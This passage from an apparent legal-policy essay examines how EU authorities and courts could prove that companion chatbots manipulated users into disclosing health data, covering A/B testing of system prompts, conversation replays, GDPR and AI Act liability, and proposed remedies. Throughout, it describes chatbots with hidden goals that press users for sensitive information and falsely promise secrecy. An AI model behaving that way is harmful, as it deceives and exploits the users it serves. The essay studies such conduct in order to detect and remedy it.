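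These powers do not help if the company has deleted the evidence. Deletion is often lawful and even desirable, since the GDPR bars companies from keeping personal data longer than necessary. Without the evidence, the side that has to prove its claim loses. If the company relies on consent, it must show that the consent was valid, which it cannot do without a record of the request. If the user claims that the chatbot manipulated her, she has to prove it.

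Suppose a company deletes chats after 30 days but keeps a short memory file with the entry "has multiple sclerosis". Nobody can then see how the chatbot obtained that fact. Under the EDPB's guidelines on consent, a company should be able to prove consent for as long as the processing continues, so it would have to keep the consent request for as long as it keeps the entry.

Users can also destroy their own evidence. A woman who is angry with a companion app may demand that the company erase everything, but she should ask for a copy first. If the company no longer needs the chats but she needs them for a legal claim, Article 18 of the GDPR also entitles her to have the company store them without using them for anything else.

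### Testing two versions of a chatbot

An authority that has obtained a system prompt can measure its effects by randomly assigning people to chatbots with different system prompts, as Zhan and colleagues did in their trial.

Suppose a company's system prompt instructs its companion chatbot to be sympathetic, describe similar experiences and find out about users' health. The authority keeps this as the persuasive version and writes a neutral one that asks about health once, in plain words, and accepts the answer. It recruits 400 people, randomly assigns each to one version, and counts how many in each group mention a health condition.

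The neutral version has to ask about health because that trial showed that asking has a large effect by itself. It also has to drop both the hidden goal and the tactics. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) reports a trial with 233 people in which a chatbot with only a hidden goal influenced decisions as effectively as one that also used established psychological tactics. An auditor who removed the tactics but kept the goal might wrongly conclude that the tactics were harmless.

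#### The average effect

In an invented example, 60 of the 200 people who talk to the neutral version (30 per cent) mention a health condition, compared with 90 of the 200 who talk to the persuasive version (45 per cent), a difference of 15 percentage points.

Some of the 15-point difference could be luck. The standard error, which measures how much the result would vary from one test to the next, is the square root of (0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 200) + (0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 200), or about 4.8 points. The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the difference, from about 6 to 24 points. Since the interval is well above zero, the persuasive prompt almost certainly increases disclosure.

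If 100,000 people used the persuasive version, about 15,000 of them (somewhere between 6,000 and 24,000) would have mentioned a health condition because of the prompt. An authority can use this estimate without knowing which people they were.

#### The individual user

A person who wants compensation needs to know whether the persuasion caused her to disclose the information. Suppose she is one of the 90 people who told the persuasive version about an illness. Judging by the neutral group, about 60 of them would have mentioned it anyway, and about 30 did so because of the persuasion. If nothing else is known about her, the chance that she disclosed it because of the persuasion is about one in three. Allowing for sampling error, the chance is between about 13 and 49 per cent.

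In an English civil court, a claimant must show that a fact is more likely than not, so a one-in-three chance is not enough. Many continental courts are stricter and require the judge to be convinced. A test can therefore show beyond reasonable doubt that a chatbot influenced thousands of people without showing that it influenced any particular one of them.

The one-third figure assumes that the persuasive version put nobody off, which may be wrong. Some people dislike a chatbot that claims to share their troubles. If 20 people in the persuasive group withheld something they would have told the neutral version, then only 40 of the 90 would have disclosed to either version. The persuasion would account for the other 50, more than half. The test cannot show how many people the persuasive version put off, because nobody can have the same first conversation with both versions. Since anyone put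 off would raise the share due to persuasion, one third is the lowest estimate these averages allow, apart from sampling error.

Evidence about the individual can also change the odds. The woman's claim is stronger if she twice refused to answer, or if she had told nobody else about her illness and the chatbot falsely promised secrecy just before she gave in. It is weaker if she mentioned the illness in her first message.

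A person can also be influenced without being exploited. Some of the 30 people may be glad that a kind question got them to talk, but the test counts them the same as people who regret it. The authority would therefore have to ask participants how they felt once they knew why the company wanted the information.

#### What a test cannot reproduce

Researchers are not allowed to cause serious harm in order to measure it, so Akbulut and colleagues studied effects below the AI Act's threshold of significant harm. An authority could therefore use a test to prove that a technique changes behaviour, but would need other evidence of harm, such as medical records or complaints.

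A test also lasts an hour or a few days, while Krook worries about harm that builds up over months. Results may not transfer either, because Akbulut and colleagues found differences between countries and subjects. A test about money in Britain therefore does little to predict results about health in India.

### When every conversation is different

A companion chatbot's replies depend on what the user has said and what the chatbot has stored about her, so an investigator has no fixed screen to inspect. The company can always argue that the investigator's test conversation differs from the complainant's.

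An investigator could partly answer this by replaying the conversation. She would load the woman's transcript up to just before the disputed message, with the same model, system prompt and memory file, and generate the next reply 100 times. Models normally give varied replies to the same input. If 80 of the 100 replies press for details about the woman's health, the company can hardly claim the original message was a rare event. If only one does, the company has a better argument, though it may still be responsible for the original message.

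A replay works only if the company has kept the exact version of the model, and companies often retire old versions. Even then, it shows how the chatbot tends to behave, not how the woman would have reacted to a different message.

Personalisation can also make the average effect misleading. A chatbot might have no effect on most people and a very strong one on lonely people, and a test on 400 volunteers could miss this. The authority could recruit more people who say they are lonely, but it would then be experimenting on the people most likely to be harmed.

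### When nobody wrote the tactic

Sometimes there is no instruction to find, because the model learned the tactic in training or, as Poonsiriwong and colleagues note, through personalisation. So a company may truthfully say that nobody told its chatbot to make users feel guilty.

Lack of intent is not a defence for most purposes, because neither the GDPR's rules on valid consent nor the AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques depends on what the company intended. Jiang and colleagues found it difficult to trace a chatbot's push to a hidden instruction, but this matters less because the company answers for its chatbot either way. It matters more when one company built the model and another wrote the system prompt, since each can blame the other. Article 82 of the GDPR makes controllers and processors involved in the same unlawful processing liable for the entire damage if they are responsible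 for it, but a developer that only supplied the model may be neither a controller nor a processor.

In *Deutsche Wohnen* (C-807/21, December 2023), the Court of Justice held that an authority can fine a company only if the company breached the GDPR intentionally or negligently. This condition is met if the company could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement. An authority would therefore ask when the company learned that its chatbot was pressing people for sensitive information, and what it did next. If users complained in March and the company was still running the same version in September, it would struggle to argue that the behaviour was accidental.

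A company should not benefit from never testing its chatbot. It can still be negligent, because published research makes the risk of exploitation foreseeable. An operator who tells a model to learn about users' health has good reason to check how it does so.

### Proposed remedies

#### Presumptions

Lawmakers could require the company, which holds the records, to disprove manipulation once the user has shown certain facts, such as a hidden instruction to collect health data and repeated requests after a refusal. The European Commission proposed a similar rule in 2022. Its AI Liability Directive would have let courts presume a causal link between a company's fault and what its AI system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

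Companies object that a presumption could make them pay for disclosures that users made freely, because it is hard to prove that they did not exploit a user. That is a good reason to make the presumption rebuttable and limit it to sensitive data. A company could then use the saved results of a fair test in its defence, which would encourage companies to run such tests.

#### Logging duties

The AI Act requires automatic logs only for high-risk systems. Extending this requirement to companion chatbots would help prove what happened, but it would also create large stores of intimate conversations, which hackers could steal and a bankrupt company could sell, as in the Character.AI case.

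A narrower duty would avoid most of this risk. Companies could keep every version of the system prompt, the model and the training objective, along with the results of A/B tests. None of these needs to contain anything about an individual. The app could let users download and keep their own conversations, with a code that proves nobody has altered them. To record consent, the company would keep only the request and the reply.

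Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could make operators register the commercial goals they give their chatbots. An investigator could then look up those goals instead of inferring them from the chatbot's replies. Dishonest operators might leave out the goals that matter most, but a false entry would be evidence against them.

#### Researcher access

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from very large platforms and search engines to study systemic risks. It could help with a chatbot inside Snapchat, which is a very large platform, but it does not cover a separate companion app, however many of its users' secrets the app holds. Extending Article 40 to such apps would let independent researchers find problems before anyone complains. They would need strict safeguards, and they could answer many questions using counts and test results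 instead of reading people's chats.

#### The Product Liability Directive

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. The claimant has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was at fault.

The directive also lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has made a plausible case. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions.

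This could help a user whose companion chatbot contributed to a serious depression, because the directive covers medically recognised harm to mental health. It would not help the woman whose chatbot persuaded her to reveal her diagnosis, because the directive does not cover a company passing that diagnosis to advertisers. The other harms it covers are death, injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, and its preamble states that privacy infringements do not by themselves trigger liability. She would have to rely on Article 82 of the GDPR, which contains neither the disclosure orders nor the presumption of a causal link.
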